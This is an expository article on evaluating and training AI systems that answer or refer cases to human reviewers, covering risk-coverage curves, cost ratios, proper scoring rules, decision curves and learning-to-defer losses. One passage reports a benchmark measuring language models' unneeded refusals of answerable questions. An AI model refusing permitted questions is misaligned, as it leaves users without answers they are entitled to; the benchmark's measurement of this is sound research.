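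Their experiments suggest that recalibration does little to close the gap. On a dataset of photographs in 100 categories, they adjusted the confidence of three neural networks with temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence. Stated confidence came much closer to actual accuracy, but the gap hardly changed. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging changes how the answers are ranked. The gap widened when the test images came from a different hospital system than the training images, so a curve drawn before deployment may no longer be accurate afterward.

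Rabanser and Papernot define the ideal curve only for errors that do equal harm and leave unequal harm to future work. Extending the definition isn't trivial. If X's error moved to rank 10, X could handle nine cases out of ten without doing any harm. Its harm-weighted AURC would still be 0.50, well above Y's 0.108, because the average always includes the step at which the AI handles everything.

### Reading a policy off the curve

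The last example illustrates a more general problem: an area covers the whole curve, but an organization uses only one threshold, or a few, and can choose one that avoids the worst part. To find the threshold that does the least total harm, it has to decide how much harm to assign to a referral. Neither AURC nor AUGRC includes that value, with or without harm weights.

Suppose each referral counts as half a unit of harm. A system's total is then the harm from errors in the cases it handles plus half a unit for each case it refers. X's lowest total is 1.5, which it reaches by handling seven cases and referring three. Y's lowest is 2.5, which it reaches by handling five, seven or nine cases. X can therefore do less harm than Y, although its harm-weighted AURC is more than 15 times as high. If each referral counts as 2 units, X's lowest total is 6 and Y's is 3, with Y handling every case. The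 two systems' lowest totals are equal when each referral counts as 1 unit.

On a plot of generalized risk, the slope at any point is the error rate of the next cases the AI would take on. When every error does the same harm, handling more cases lowers the total of fees and harm as long as this slope is below the fee divided by the harm per error, which is Chow's threshold again. Curves from small test sets are jagged, so comparing the totals at every step is safer than stopping at the first error. With a fee of 0.8, Y's total would be 4.0 if it stopped just before its first error, but 2.8 if it handled nine cases.

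Adding a fixed penalty per referral to the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) would not change how systems rank. AUGRC averages over all coverages, so every system refers the same share of cases on average, and the penalty would add the same amount to every score. The penalty matters only if it influences the choice of threshold, as it does in scores that average over penalty ratios instead of coverages.

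Some organizations will not accept any missed referrals, so they need the zero-miss point, the highest coverage before the first error, which is 70% for X and 50% for Y. This number is unreliable when it is based on few cases. Seven correct answers in a row are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of up to 35%, and it takes about 300 to bring that limit down to 1%. These limits are too low if the same cases were used to choose the threshold, because it was chosen for having no errors before it. A fresh set of cases gives a fairer test. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) scores this by setting thresholds for a range of target error rates and measuring how far the actual rates on test cases are from the targets.

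Areas also ignore the difference between needed and unneeded referrals. When X handles seven cases, it refers one error and two correct answers. When Y handles five, it refers three errors and two correct answers. Y's reviewers have more work, but both systems have made two unneeded referrals and missed none. If only missed and unneeded referrals count as harm, as in the 1,000-case example, the two policies are equally good. An evaluator can recover these numbers from a plain risk-coverage curve, but not from the area, which averages over the curve. X's curve shows one error in ten cases at full coverage and none in the first seven, so exactly one of the three referrals was needed.

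*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does penalize unneeded refusals. It tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions, half of which the models should decline because information is missing or a premise is false. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, an unneeded refusal loses 2, and a wrong answer loses an amount that depends on the question. These amounts are based on comparisons by language models, which looked at questions in groups of four and picked the ones where failure would have the greatest and least consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and declined 62% of those it should have declined. Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly answered only 62% but declined 92%, and it scored higher overall, 0.82 to 0.73.

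The score also doesn't count the work of the person who handles a refused question, since a justified refusal earns as much as a correct answer. The main comparison used only whether each model answered or refused, not graded confidence, so it shows more about how the models behave at one setting than about how well they rank their answers.

Finally, a risk-coverage curve uses the AI's stated confidences only to rank the cases. If X halved all its confidences, its curve, AURC and AUGRC would stay the same. But with R at 4, the AI should answer only when its confidence is above 80%, so X would refer every case. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold from the curve, but setting it from R, as in the previous section, requires calibrated probabilities, which the developer has to test separately.

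### A study that assumes unequal costs and scores equal ones

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims. A language model breaks a claim into conditions, and a second model compares each condition with the evidence. The system then supports the claim, refutes it or reports that the evidence is insufficient, and it abstains if its confidence is too low. The paper assumes that supporting an unsupported claim does more harm than rejecting a supported one, and that abstaining does no harm. The decision rules reflect the first assumption. On the claim-checking test, the system refutes a claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, but supports it only if there is evidence for every critical condition.

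The evaluation drops the assumption that some errors do more harm than others. It counts every error as 1, whether a false support or a false refutation, in the selective risk, in AURC and in the error rates at 80% and 90% coverage. The results therefore can't show whether the cautious rules reduced the more harmful mistake. The assumption that abstaining is free is also a problem because, taken literally, it means no system can beat one that never answers.

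An AURC can also hide a rise in errors over part of the curve. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the error rate at first rose as coverage fell for all six language models tested, although Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that risk consistently falls with coverage. With Flan-T5, for example, the error rate was 44% when the system answered everything, 45.1% at 90% coverage and 46.3% at 80%. Its AURC, which averages the error rate across all coverages, was 0.389. Random referral would give about 0.44, so the confidence score must have helped at lower coverages. But at the high coverages a busy organization would probably use, it did worse than referring cases at random.

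Every scientific claim in the SciFact test had the label "insufficient evidence". With the evidence check switched off, the system always gave that answer, and it scored 100% accuracy, an AURC of zero and a macro-F1 (the average of separate scores for the three possible labels) of exactly one third. Those scores can occur together only if no claim had a different label. The test therefore contained no supported claims for the system to reject, so one of the two mistakes whose harms the authors had distinguished could not occur.

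## How can a system be scored when nobody has fixed the cost ratio?

Suppose an organization can say only that a missed referral does either 5 or 50 times as much harm as an unneeded one. In the 1,000-case example, Policy A does 170 units of harm at a ratio of 5 and 1,070 at a ratio of 50, while Policy B does 362 and 452. If the two ratios seem equally likely, A averages 620 units and B averages 407, so B looks like the better choice.

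Scores that leave R open add up the costs from this calculation over a range of ratios, with each cost weighted by how much its ratio matters.

### Familiar scores are already averages

Several standard scores for probabilities are averages of this kind. Let c be the referral threshold, 1/(1 + R), and scale the harms of the two mistakes to add up to 1. An unneeded referral then has a harm of c, and a missed one has a harm of 1 − c. When R is 4, these harms are 0.2 and 0.8.

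Suppose the AI states a 20% probability that a case needs a person, and it does. The AI would have missed the case only at thresholds above 20%, so its penalty is the sum of 1 − c over all thresholds c from 20% to 100%, each multiplied by its weight. If every threshold has a weight of 2, the sum is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. This is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Weights of 1/(c(1 − c)) give −ln(0.2), or 1.61, which is log loss. Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%, where R is 1.

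| Score | Weight on threshold c | Penalty if the AI stated 40% | 20% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (counted as errors) | all at 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 2 everywhere | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Log loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 0.92 | 1.61 | 3.91 |

The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting its true probabilities. Every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a mixture of cost-weighted error counts, and the rules differ only in their weights. This result goes back to Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), and *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) states it compactly.

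The Brier score weights all thresholds evenly, so half of its weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a missed referral does less harm than an unneeded one, and only a tenth falls on ratios above 9. Log loss is even on a logarithmic scale of R, where ratios from 1 to 10 count as much as ratios from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000, although it is usually described as concentrating its weight on the extremes. Neither score is neutral, because even weighting on any scale involves an assumption about R.

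### Choosing the weights deliberately

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, asked which common metrics correspond to any set of weights. They call a metric decision-aligned with a family of decisions if some set of weights makes it always rank two sets of predictions in the same order as their weighted average cost, ties included. For yes-or-no decisions with a fixed cost for each kind of mistake, accuracy, the Brier score and log loss are decision-aligned. Expected calibration error, which groups cases with similar stated probabilities and measures how far each group's average is from the observed frequency, is not decision-aligned under any weights, and neither is the area under the retention curve, another name for AURC.

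AURC and calibration error both fail because the effect of changing one prediction depends on the other predictions. The total cost of many separate decisions is a sum over cases, so whether a change to one prediction helps or hurts can't depend on the others. In an example from the paper, an AI makes one correct prediction and one wrong one, and is 80% sure of the wrong one. If its confidence in the correct prediction drops from 90% to 51%, AURC rises from 0.25 to 0.75, because the error is now the more confident of the two. If the other prediction had been correct with 99% confidence, the same drop would have left AURC unchanged. Similarly, raising one stated probability improves calibration error if the other probabilities in its group are too low on average and worsens it if they are too high, whether or not that case needed a person.

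This is a strict test, since a single disagreement fails it. A metric that fails can still be a useful guide, and passing doesn't guarantee that a metric is useful. Schneider and colleagues call the weights behind all three familiar scores pathological. That seems harsh on the Brier score, but it is a fair warning that few users of these scores would have picked those weights.

They propose choosing the weights openly instead. For yes-or-no decisions they use a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which peaks at a threshold of 10%, where R is 9. Its median corresponds to a ratio of 5.8, and 90% of the weight lies between ratios of 1.7 and 29. Under these weights, the three penalties in the table would be 0.02, 0.23 and 0.81. Stating 40% for a case that needed a person incurs almost no penalty, because the AI would still have referred it at nearly every ratio that has much weight.

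To test the metric, Schneider and colleagues trained ten kinds of model on each of five datasets and ranked the models by each metric and by the actual cost of their decisions. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. A τ of 0.8 means that two rankings put nine in ten pairs of models in the same order, though the paper incorrectly says eight in ten. The table gives the median over 100 repeats.

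| Dataset | Beta-weighted metric | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy | AURC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Ionosphere | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Mushroom | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Sonar | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

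The new metric came first on all five datasets, beating log loss by 0.07 to 0.15, but it had an advantage because the researchers drew the actual costs from the same Beta distribution that the metric uses. AURC, which fails the alignment test, did better than log loss on two of the five.

The differences were larger when models had to predict a number and could abstain for a fixed penalty, a setup closer to referral. The weighted metric matched to this task had a τ between 0.33 and 0.92, while τ for log loss ranged from −0.48 to 0.81 and was negative on two datasets. In a third task, models had to pick a fixed number of cases, as a team with limited review time would. None of the standard metrics was aligned with that task, and the metric designed for it had the highest median on three of the five datasets.

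Schneider and colleagues also tested decisions whose costs they had not drawn themselves. In one, a wind farm sells electricity a day ahead, pays a penalty if it delivers more or less than it promised, and can decline to bid when the forecast is too uncertain. The weighted metrics had a median τ of 0.16, against 0.09 for the best conventional one. The paper describes this as a stable positive alignment, but the evidence is weak because the ranges across resamples extend down to −0.16 and −0.11.

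Schneider and colleagues tested the effect of wrong weights by moving the peak of the actual costs from a threshold of 10% to 20%, 50% and 90% without changing the metric. The metric's alignment with the actual costs weakened only slightly, even at 90%, where an unneeded referral does nine times the harm of a missed one. This is probably because some of the ten models were better than others at every ratio. The weights should matter more when systems are close in quality and differ mainly in how cautious they are, as language models often do. The researchers acknowledge that someone could pick weights to favor a particular model, and they recommend publishing the weights and reporting metrics for at least two kinds of decision.

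### Varying the price of a referral

In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) built a similar average for systems that give a confidence with each answer. The name stands for "expected cost for uncertainty augmented systems". A wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and a referral costs a fee γ between 0 and 1. The AI refers a question when its stated probability of being wrong is above γ. The score adds up the cost over all fees, with weights proportional to γ^(n−1), where the evaluator chooses n.

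For open-ended questions, where the number of possible answers is practically unlimited, the score for one answer is

- u + e × ln(1/u) when n = 0;
- u^(n+1) + e × (1 − u^n) × (n + 1)/n when n is above 0,

where e is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The first term comes from the fees below u, at which the AI would have referred the question and paid the fee. The second comes from the fees above u, at which it would have given its answer. ECUAS is the average over all questions.

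The value of n determines how heavily the score penalizes confident errors. At n = 0, the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.4 if the AI was 90% confident and 6.9 if it was 99.9% confident, and the penalty has no upper limit. At n = 1, which weights all fees evenly, these penalties are 1.8 and 2.0. At n = 128, nearly all the weight is on fees that make a referral almost as bad as an error, where referring is hardly ever worthwhile, so both penalties are about 1 and the score is almost the plain error rate. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, because it gives the most weight to low fees, which make an error many times as bad as a referral.

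The cost of an error stays at 1 throughout, and only the fee varies. In practice, a company often knows what it pays its reviewers but is unsure how much harm an error does. If the formula for n = 0 is rewritten with the fee fixed at 1 and the harm unknown, it equals the expected cost for someone who believes there is a 50% chance that an error does less than twice the harm of a review, and only a 5% chance that it does more than 20 times as much. At n = 1, that 5% falls to 0.25%. So n = 0 is the most cautious setting available, but a hospital that is sure an error does more harm than 20 reviews should put its weights on the ratios it believes in.

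Estienne and colleagues mainly criticize AURC for not measuring whether the stated probabilities are right, and their tests support this. They recalibrated the confidences of VGG19, a neural network, on photographs in 100 categories. Its calibration error fell from 0.197 to 0.044, and its ECUAS at n = 0 fell from 0.97 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is the score of a system that uses only the frequency of each category. Its AURC worsened slightly, from 0.082 to 0.092.

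They also compared ways of getting confidence scores from language models on 455 trivia questions, after checking the answers by hand. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one method used the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and another asked the model to state its confidence as a number. The two had almost the same AURC (0.025 and 0.024), but which one scored better depended on the evaluator's choice of n. At n = 0, the word probabilities were far better (0.27 against 0.46), while at n = 128 the stated numbers were slightly better (0.109 against 0.120), because the answers that came with them were more often right.

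One AURC figure in that comparison, 0.673 for a model with a 23% error rate, can't be right under the usual definition, because even the worst possible ranking would give only about 0.57. The contrast for Gemini doesn't depend on that figure. Estienne and colleagues also say that ECUAS may not suit users who plan to set their threshold by testing values on real data and don't need meaningful probabilities.

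### Weights for individual cases

The averages above treat mistakes of the same kind as equally harmful. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* gives each case its own cost, even when nobody has put a figure on the harm. If several people have labeled a case, the cost of getting it wrong is the absolute value of ln((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1)). Misclassifying a comment that all ten labelers called toxic costs 2.40, and misclassifying one with a 6–4 vote costs 0.34. The normalized excess cost is the total cost of the system's errors divided by the cost of getting every case wrong.

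On a large set of online comments, a simple text classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a normalized excess cost of only 1.8%, so most of its errors were on comments that people disagreed about. Other ways of turning votes into costs gave normalized excess costs of 1.6% and 0.9%. Using normalized excess cost instead of the error rate rarely changed which method looked best, since the rank correlation between the two measures was at least 0.95.

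Agreement among raters is an odd proxy for harm, though. An error on a mild insult that everyone recognizes is penalized more than an error on a veiled threat that four people in ten overlook. When raters split 5–5 on a comment, the AI can decide either way without penalty, although an even split is one of the better reasons to ask a person. The paper warns that treating errors on ambiguous cases as minor could excuse poor performance on cases that are hard because they affect groups with few members among the raters. It recommends checking whether low agreement is concentrated in particular groups, which seems essential for value questions.

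### Plotting every ratio

An evaluator can also skip the weights and plot a policy's harm at every ratio. Drummond and Holte's cost curves, a standard tool for comparing classifiers, do this with a horizontal axis that combines R with how common each type of case is. For the 1,000 cases, never referring causes 50R units of harm and always referring causes 950. The horizontal position is 50R/(50R + 950), and the height is the policy's harm divided by 50R + 950. At R = 5, Policy A causes 170 units of harm, so its height is 170/1,200, or 0.14.

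On this plot every fixed policy is a straight line, and the lowest line at each point belongs to the policy that does the least harm there. The axis accounts for how common cases that need a person are, so the plot still works if they become more frequent, as long as the AI catches the same share of them and makes unneeded referrals at the same rate. The lower edge of all the lines shows how much harm a system does when its operator picks the best threshold for each cost ratio. A system that sets its threshold from its own stated probabilities may do more harm than this, and the difference is due to poor calibration.

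*Decision Curve Analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006), a medical version of this method, plots net benefit against the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would treat. For referrals, net benefit is the number of needed referrals, minus the number of unneeded ones divided by R, all divided by the number of cases. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but no lower, is implicitly using a ratio of 9, so the plot lets clinicians think in terms of risks instead of ratios of harm. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 cases, and never referring always scores zero.

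| R | Threshold | Harm: A | Harm: B | Net benefit: A | Net benefit: B | Net benefit: always refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 110 | 356 | −5 | −128 | −425 |
| 5 | 17% | 170 | 362 | 16 | −22 | −140 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 470 | 392 | 27 | 30 | 3 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1,070 | 452 | 29 | 41 | 31 |

At a given ratio, the policy with the higher net benefit always has the lower total harm, because the harm equals 50R minus R times the net benefit per 1,000 cases. Net benefit also shows when a policy isn't worth using. At R = 5, Policy B is worse than referring nothing, and at R = 50, Policy A is worse than referring everything.

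Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, a paper by researchers in Delft, Trento and Zurich, take a similar approach to teams of people and AI. They use the points scheme from tests of language models: 1 for a correct answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for a referral. If the AI refers a share ρ of the cases and answers a share α of the rest correctly, its value per case is

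(1 − ρ) × (α − k(1 − α)).

A negative value means that the organization would do better to send every case to a person.

Sayin and colleagues calculated this value at six settings of k from 0 to 10. In one test, models trained on reviews of other products had to judge whether reviews of electronics were favorable. A model trained with an elaborate method was 80.8% accurate, compared with 76.2% for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The elaborate model also had a higher value at k = 2 (0.44 against 0.34), but its value was slightly lower at k = 4 (0.15 against 0.16) and far lower at k = 10 (−0.58 against 0.03). Much of the loss came from overconfidence. After recalibration, the elaborate model's value at k = 10 rose to zero because it now referred nearly every review, while logistic regression's rose to 0.10.

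Sayin and colleagues say that choosing a model by accuracy sets the cost of errors to zero. By accuracy they mean the share of correct answers when the AI answers everything, and answering everything is sure to be the best policy only if errors do no harm. This is consistent with the earlier point that accuracy sets R to 1, because accuracy there meant the share of cases correctly sorted between the AI and a person.

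### What an average hides

If a policy never changes its threshold, averaging its harm over cost ratios is equivalent to choosing one ratio. The harm from A and B changes linearly with the threshold c, so any weighted average equals the harm at the average threshold. Even weights have an average threshold of 50% (a ratio of 1), where never referring scores best. Schneider and colleagues' Beta weights have an average threshold of one sixth (a ratio of 5), where A scores best. If a system adjusts its threshold to each ratio, the average doesn't reduce to a single ratio, but the score still depends on the weights.

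Which policy scores better also depends on the unit of harm. In the example at the start of this section, where ratios of 5 and 50 were equally likely, B did less harm on average than A (407 against 620). That calculation fixed the harm of an unneeded referral at 1. If the harms of the two mistakes add up to 1 at each ratio instead, as they do in the Brier score and log loss, A does less harm (24.7 against 34.6), even though the ratios and their probabilities are the same. The first calculation is equivalent to using a single ratio of 27.5 and the second to using 9.7, and the two policies do equal harm at 15.7. Elkan's rule that rescaling all the harms leaves decisions unchanged holds at any one ratio, but an average across ratios changes if each ratio is rescaled differently.

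The first calculation makes sense if the organization knows the harm of an unneeded referral, such as ten minutes of a reviewer's time, and is unsure only about the harm of a missed one. If it knows only the harm of a missed referral, it should fix that harm at 1 instead. People who publish scores rarely say which situation they assume.

Comparing systems on a plot, one ratio at a time, avoids both problems. If one system does less harm at every ratio that anyone considers plausible, it is better under any weights and in any unit. If the curves cross within the plausible range, the plot doesn't settle which system is better, but it narrows the question considerably. People choosing between A and B need only decide whether a missed referral is more or less than 15.7 times as harmful as an unneeded one, which should be easier than agreeing on a weight for every ratio.

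Plots become unwieldy for a leaderboard with dozens of systems and datasets, so a single number is hard to avoid. As a compromise, Flores and colleagues suggest a Brier score that counts only a chosen range of thresholds, so that ratios nobody finds plausible can't affect the result. Anyone who publishes such a number should also give the weights, the unit of harm and the ratios at which the leading systems change rank.

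## How is a system trained to refer when the two mistakes cost different amounts?

The threshold rule determines which of a finished AI's answers to trust. Learning to defer makes referral part of the training instead. The system learns which cases a particular expert handles better, and it can focus on the rest.

### The objective

If the system acts on a case, the loss is the harm done by its answer. If it refers the case, the loss is the harm done by the expert's answer, plus a consultation fee. Training looks for the answers and referrals that minimize the average of

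(1 − r) × (loss from the AI's answer) + r × (loss from the expert's answer + c),

where r is 1 for a referral and 0 otherwise, and c is the fee.

With a fixed penalty for each referral, as in Chow's rule, the second half would be r × c, which leaves out the expert's mistakes. Suppose a mistake does 10 units of harm, a review does 1, and the AI is wrong on 40% of a certain kind of case. Acting then does 4 units of harm on average, so with a fixed penalty of 1, the AI should refer. But if the expert is wrong on 45% of these cases, referring does an average of 5.5 units of harm, including the review, so the AI should act.

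An expert's mistakes also complicate the cost ratio. With the same figures, referring a case instead of acting on it changes the loss as follows.

| AI's answer | Expert's answer | Change in loss from referring |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | −9 |
| Right | Right | +1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | +1 |
| Right | Wrong | +11 |

Only the cases in the top row needed a referral, and missing one loses 9 units. An unneeded referral usually wastes 1 unit of the expert's time, which makes R equal to 9. But if the expert replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the referral loses 11 units, and R is about 0.8. The objective adds up the losses directly, so it doesn't need one value of R for all cases.

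### Why training needs a substitute loss

Neural networks learn by following the slope of a loss, but this loss is flat almost everywhere. A small change to the network usually changes none of its decisions, so the average loss stays the same.

Searching for the best rules directly is also impractical. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest version, where one linear boundary separates the AI's two answers and another separates the cases it refers. They proved that even when some pair of boundaries makes no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair appreciably better than a coin toss, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Without referrals, finding a perfect linear boundary is easy whenever one exists. Their exact method, based on integer programming, works only for problems of moderate size.

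Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smoother function that stands in for the real loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the real loss. The standard form of this guarantee, Bayes consistency, assumes that the model can represent any function. The guarantee shows that training has the right target, but not how close a particular network will get to it.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced learning to defer. According to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), its loss treats the AI and the expert as a mixture, weighting the loss of each by the probability of choosing it. Mozannar and Sontag showed that this surrogate loss is not consistent. When they tried their own version of it on photographs, the AI's loss on the training examples fell toward zero while the expert's stayed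 constant, so the system learned never to refer.

### Referral as an extra answer

Mozannar and Sontag treated referral as one more possible answer, so for a question with K answers, the system chooses among K + 1 options. Each training example gives a cost for every option. The cost of an answer is the harm it would have done, and the cost of referral is the expert's loss plus the fee. The system learns to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, a standard problem known as cost-sensitive learning.

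The network gives each option i a share qᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. The loss on one example is the sum over all options of

−(highest cost − cost of option i) × ln(qᵢ).

Each option's weight is the amount it saves compared with the worst option, and this is where unequal harms enter. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied forecasts of days when a river is too warm for salmon. They assigned a cost of 100 to missing a warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. With those costs and an expert who is always right, Mozannar and Sontag's loss would use these weights:

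| | Warn | Don't warn | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on a warm day | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Weight on a warm day | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Cost on a cool day | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight on a cool day | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average cost at a 2% chance of warmth | 2.94 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Average weight at a 2% chance of warmth | 2.00 | 2.94 | 3.94 |

The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the average weights, so referral gets the largest share, 44%. Referral also has the lowest average cost. The option with the largest share always does, because average cost and average weight add up to the same number for every option (4.94 here). With these costs, the system should refer whenever the chance of a warm day is between 1% and 67%.

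If every error does 1 unit of harm and referring itself adds none, the loss simplifies to −ln(q) for the correct answer, plus −ln(q) for referral whenever the expert was right. Much of the later work starts from this version. If the expert is right with probability a, the best share for referral is a/(1 + a), and the best share for each answer is its probability divided by 1 + a. For example, when the AI's best answer is 60% likely to be right and the expert is 80% likely to be right, that answer gets a share of 0.33 and referral gets 0.44, so the system refers.

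Mozannar and Sontag compared their method with training the AI and a model of the expert separately, then using whichever was more confident. The test used small photographs in ten categories, with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the categories. Their method was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the separate models.

In another test, the AI was too simple to learn both groups of cases, and the expert was as good as possible on one of them. The consistent loss only matched the separate models. A modified loss that trained the AI solely on cases the expert got wrong was 6.4 percentage points more accurate, although it isn't consistent in general. A system trained with it could refer a case to an expert who is right half the time even when the AI is 90% sure of its answer. Consistency is a weak guide to performance when the model is too simple for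 the task.

A third test simulated the expert from crowd-workers' labels. The new method raised accuracy from 95.1% to 96.3%, but it lowered the share of images the AI handled from 79% to 52%. This test had no penalty for referrals. With one, the new method would have scored better only if an error counted as much as more than about 23 referrals.

### Which costs the guarantees cover

Mozannar and Sontag's general loss is Bayes-consistent for arbitrary costs, as the river example illustrates. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) write in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that the early surrogates and their guarantees held only for costs based on classification error, which is true of the simplified loss but not the general one.

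Mao and colleagues describe a later extension that multiplies the referral term by one minus the cost of referring, which can include both the expert's mistakes and a fee. But every mistake by the AI still has a cost of 1, so missing a warm day counts the same as a false alarm. A developer who needs to distinguish them has to use the general loss or weight the training examples.

Mao and colleagues also identified losses that have three guarantees at once for any such referral cost. The first is Bayes consistency, and the second is a bound on the real loss for the functions that a given model can represent. The third is realizable consistency, which means that if the model can achieve zero loss, minimizing the surrogate will achieve it. This last guarantee is of little use when every referral adds to the loss, because a system can then achieve zero loss only if it never refers and never makes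 a mistake.

### Several experts

A system may be able to choose among several reviewers with different skills and fees. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) treat referral to each reviewer as a separate option with its own cost. They also extend realizable consistency to this setting, where earlier losses lacked it.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, argue that experts and answers shouldn't compete for shares. In the earlier case, the AI's best answer had a share of 0.33 and referral had 0.44. If seven copies of the expert join the pool, those shares shrink to 0.08 and 0.11. The order is unchanged, so the loss is still consistent, but the gap the network has to learn is a quarter as large.

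Their alternative method estimates the probability of each answer and, separately, each expert's chance of being right. The system refers a case to the best expert if that expert is more likely to be right than the AI. They tested this on photographs, using simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
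|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| AI alone | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Shared scores, simplified 2020 loss | 81.5 | 79.0 | 71.2 |
| Shared scores, 2025 loss | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |

The last row shows the equal-cost, no-fee version of the loss with the strongest guarantees in the 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues. The AI trained with it was right on only about 10% of the images, no better than guessing among ten categories, so the system was apparently referring almost everything. Montreuil and colleagues point out that this loss gives only a weak training signal when the network starts far from an acceptable answer. With real human labels, the differences were much smaller. Separate estimates reached 96.2%, and the other ways of learning to defer reached between 94.6% and 96.0%.

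They also tested consultation fees. As the most expensive expert's fee rose from nothing to 0.8 times the cost of an error, the share of cases the AI kept rose from 77% to 94%. Separate estimates had the lowest total cost at every fee.

An expert's accuracy may also depend on what information the expert sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses both an expert and a source of information for that expert, such as search results, where each carries a fee. The paper gives an example of an inconsistent surrogate. Suppose Expert 1 has an expected cost of 0.10 without the extra information and 0.90 with it, while Expert 2 has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is Expert 1 without the information. A natural surrogate multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice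 of information. One version ranks each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which is 0.60 for Expert 1 and 0.40 for Expert 2. It therefore picks Expert 2, because Expert 1's score includes the 0.90 cost of an option that the system would never use.

Their method estimates how often each combination of expert and information leads to an error, then adds the fees. On a fact-checking task, its average loss including fees was 0.576, against 0.584 for a method that treats every combination as an extra answer. On fraud detection, the figures were 0.253 and 0.258. These gains are small, and the researchers measured them on data they had also used to choose some of the method's settings.

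### Experts who change

Reviewers work shifts, leave, and get better or worse at the job. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, developed a method that updates after every case and chooses among whichever experts are available. It receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. Under their assumptions, its total regret, meaning its extra loss compared with the best fixed rule, grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. The upper bound on average regret per case therefore falls tenfold when the number of cases grows a thousandfold.

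To keep learning, the method sometimes has to choose at random. This may be unacceptable if a missed referral does severe harm, because the system will sometimes act on cases it would otherwise have referred.

Dang and colleagues' scaling of the costs also shifts the referral threshold. Their theory requires every cost to be between 0 and 1, so they divide the expert's costs by their maximum but leave the cost of an AI error at 1. Suppose the fee is a quarter of the cost of an error and the expert is right 90% of the time. Referring then costs 0.35 on average before scaling and 0.28 after. The system will therefore refer cases with a 30% chance of an AI error, although acting on them has a lower average cost before scaling. Dividing all the costs by the same number, as Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues do, avoids this shift.

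### When the cost ratio changes

A system trained with one weighting of missed and unneeded referrals may need a different weighting a year later. Its developer can retrain it or just move the referral threshold.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, note that a consistency guarantee typically holds for one fixed cost, so each new cost may require training another referral rule from scratch. They tested whether moving the threshold could replace retraining. They trained a referral score for a fixed AI on general and medical images, including datasets with wrong labels, rare categories or an expert who knew only some categories, and then changed only the threshold. Their method stayed competitive across referral rates, even though the guarantee didn't cover this use. But the test counted all errors equally, so it is better evidence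 about a change in the referral fee than about a change in the relative harm of different errors.

Separate estimates make a new fee easy to apply, because the system can put them straight into Shaikh's rule for reviewers who make mistakes. Shared scores are less convenient because training doesn't keep the estimates they give below 100%. With the simplified loss, the expert's estimated chance of being right is q/(1 − q), where q is the share for referral, so a share of 0.6 gives 150%. If the relative harm of misses and false alarms changes, the system also needs to know how often the expert makes each kind of error.

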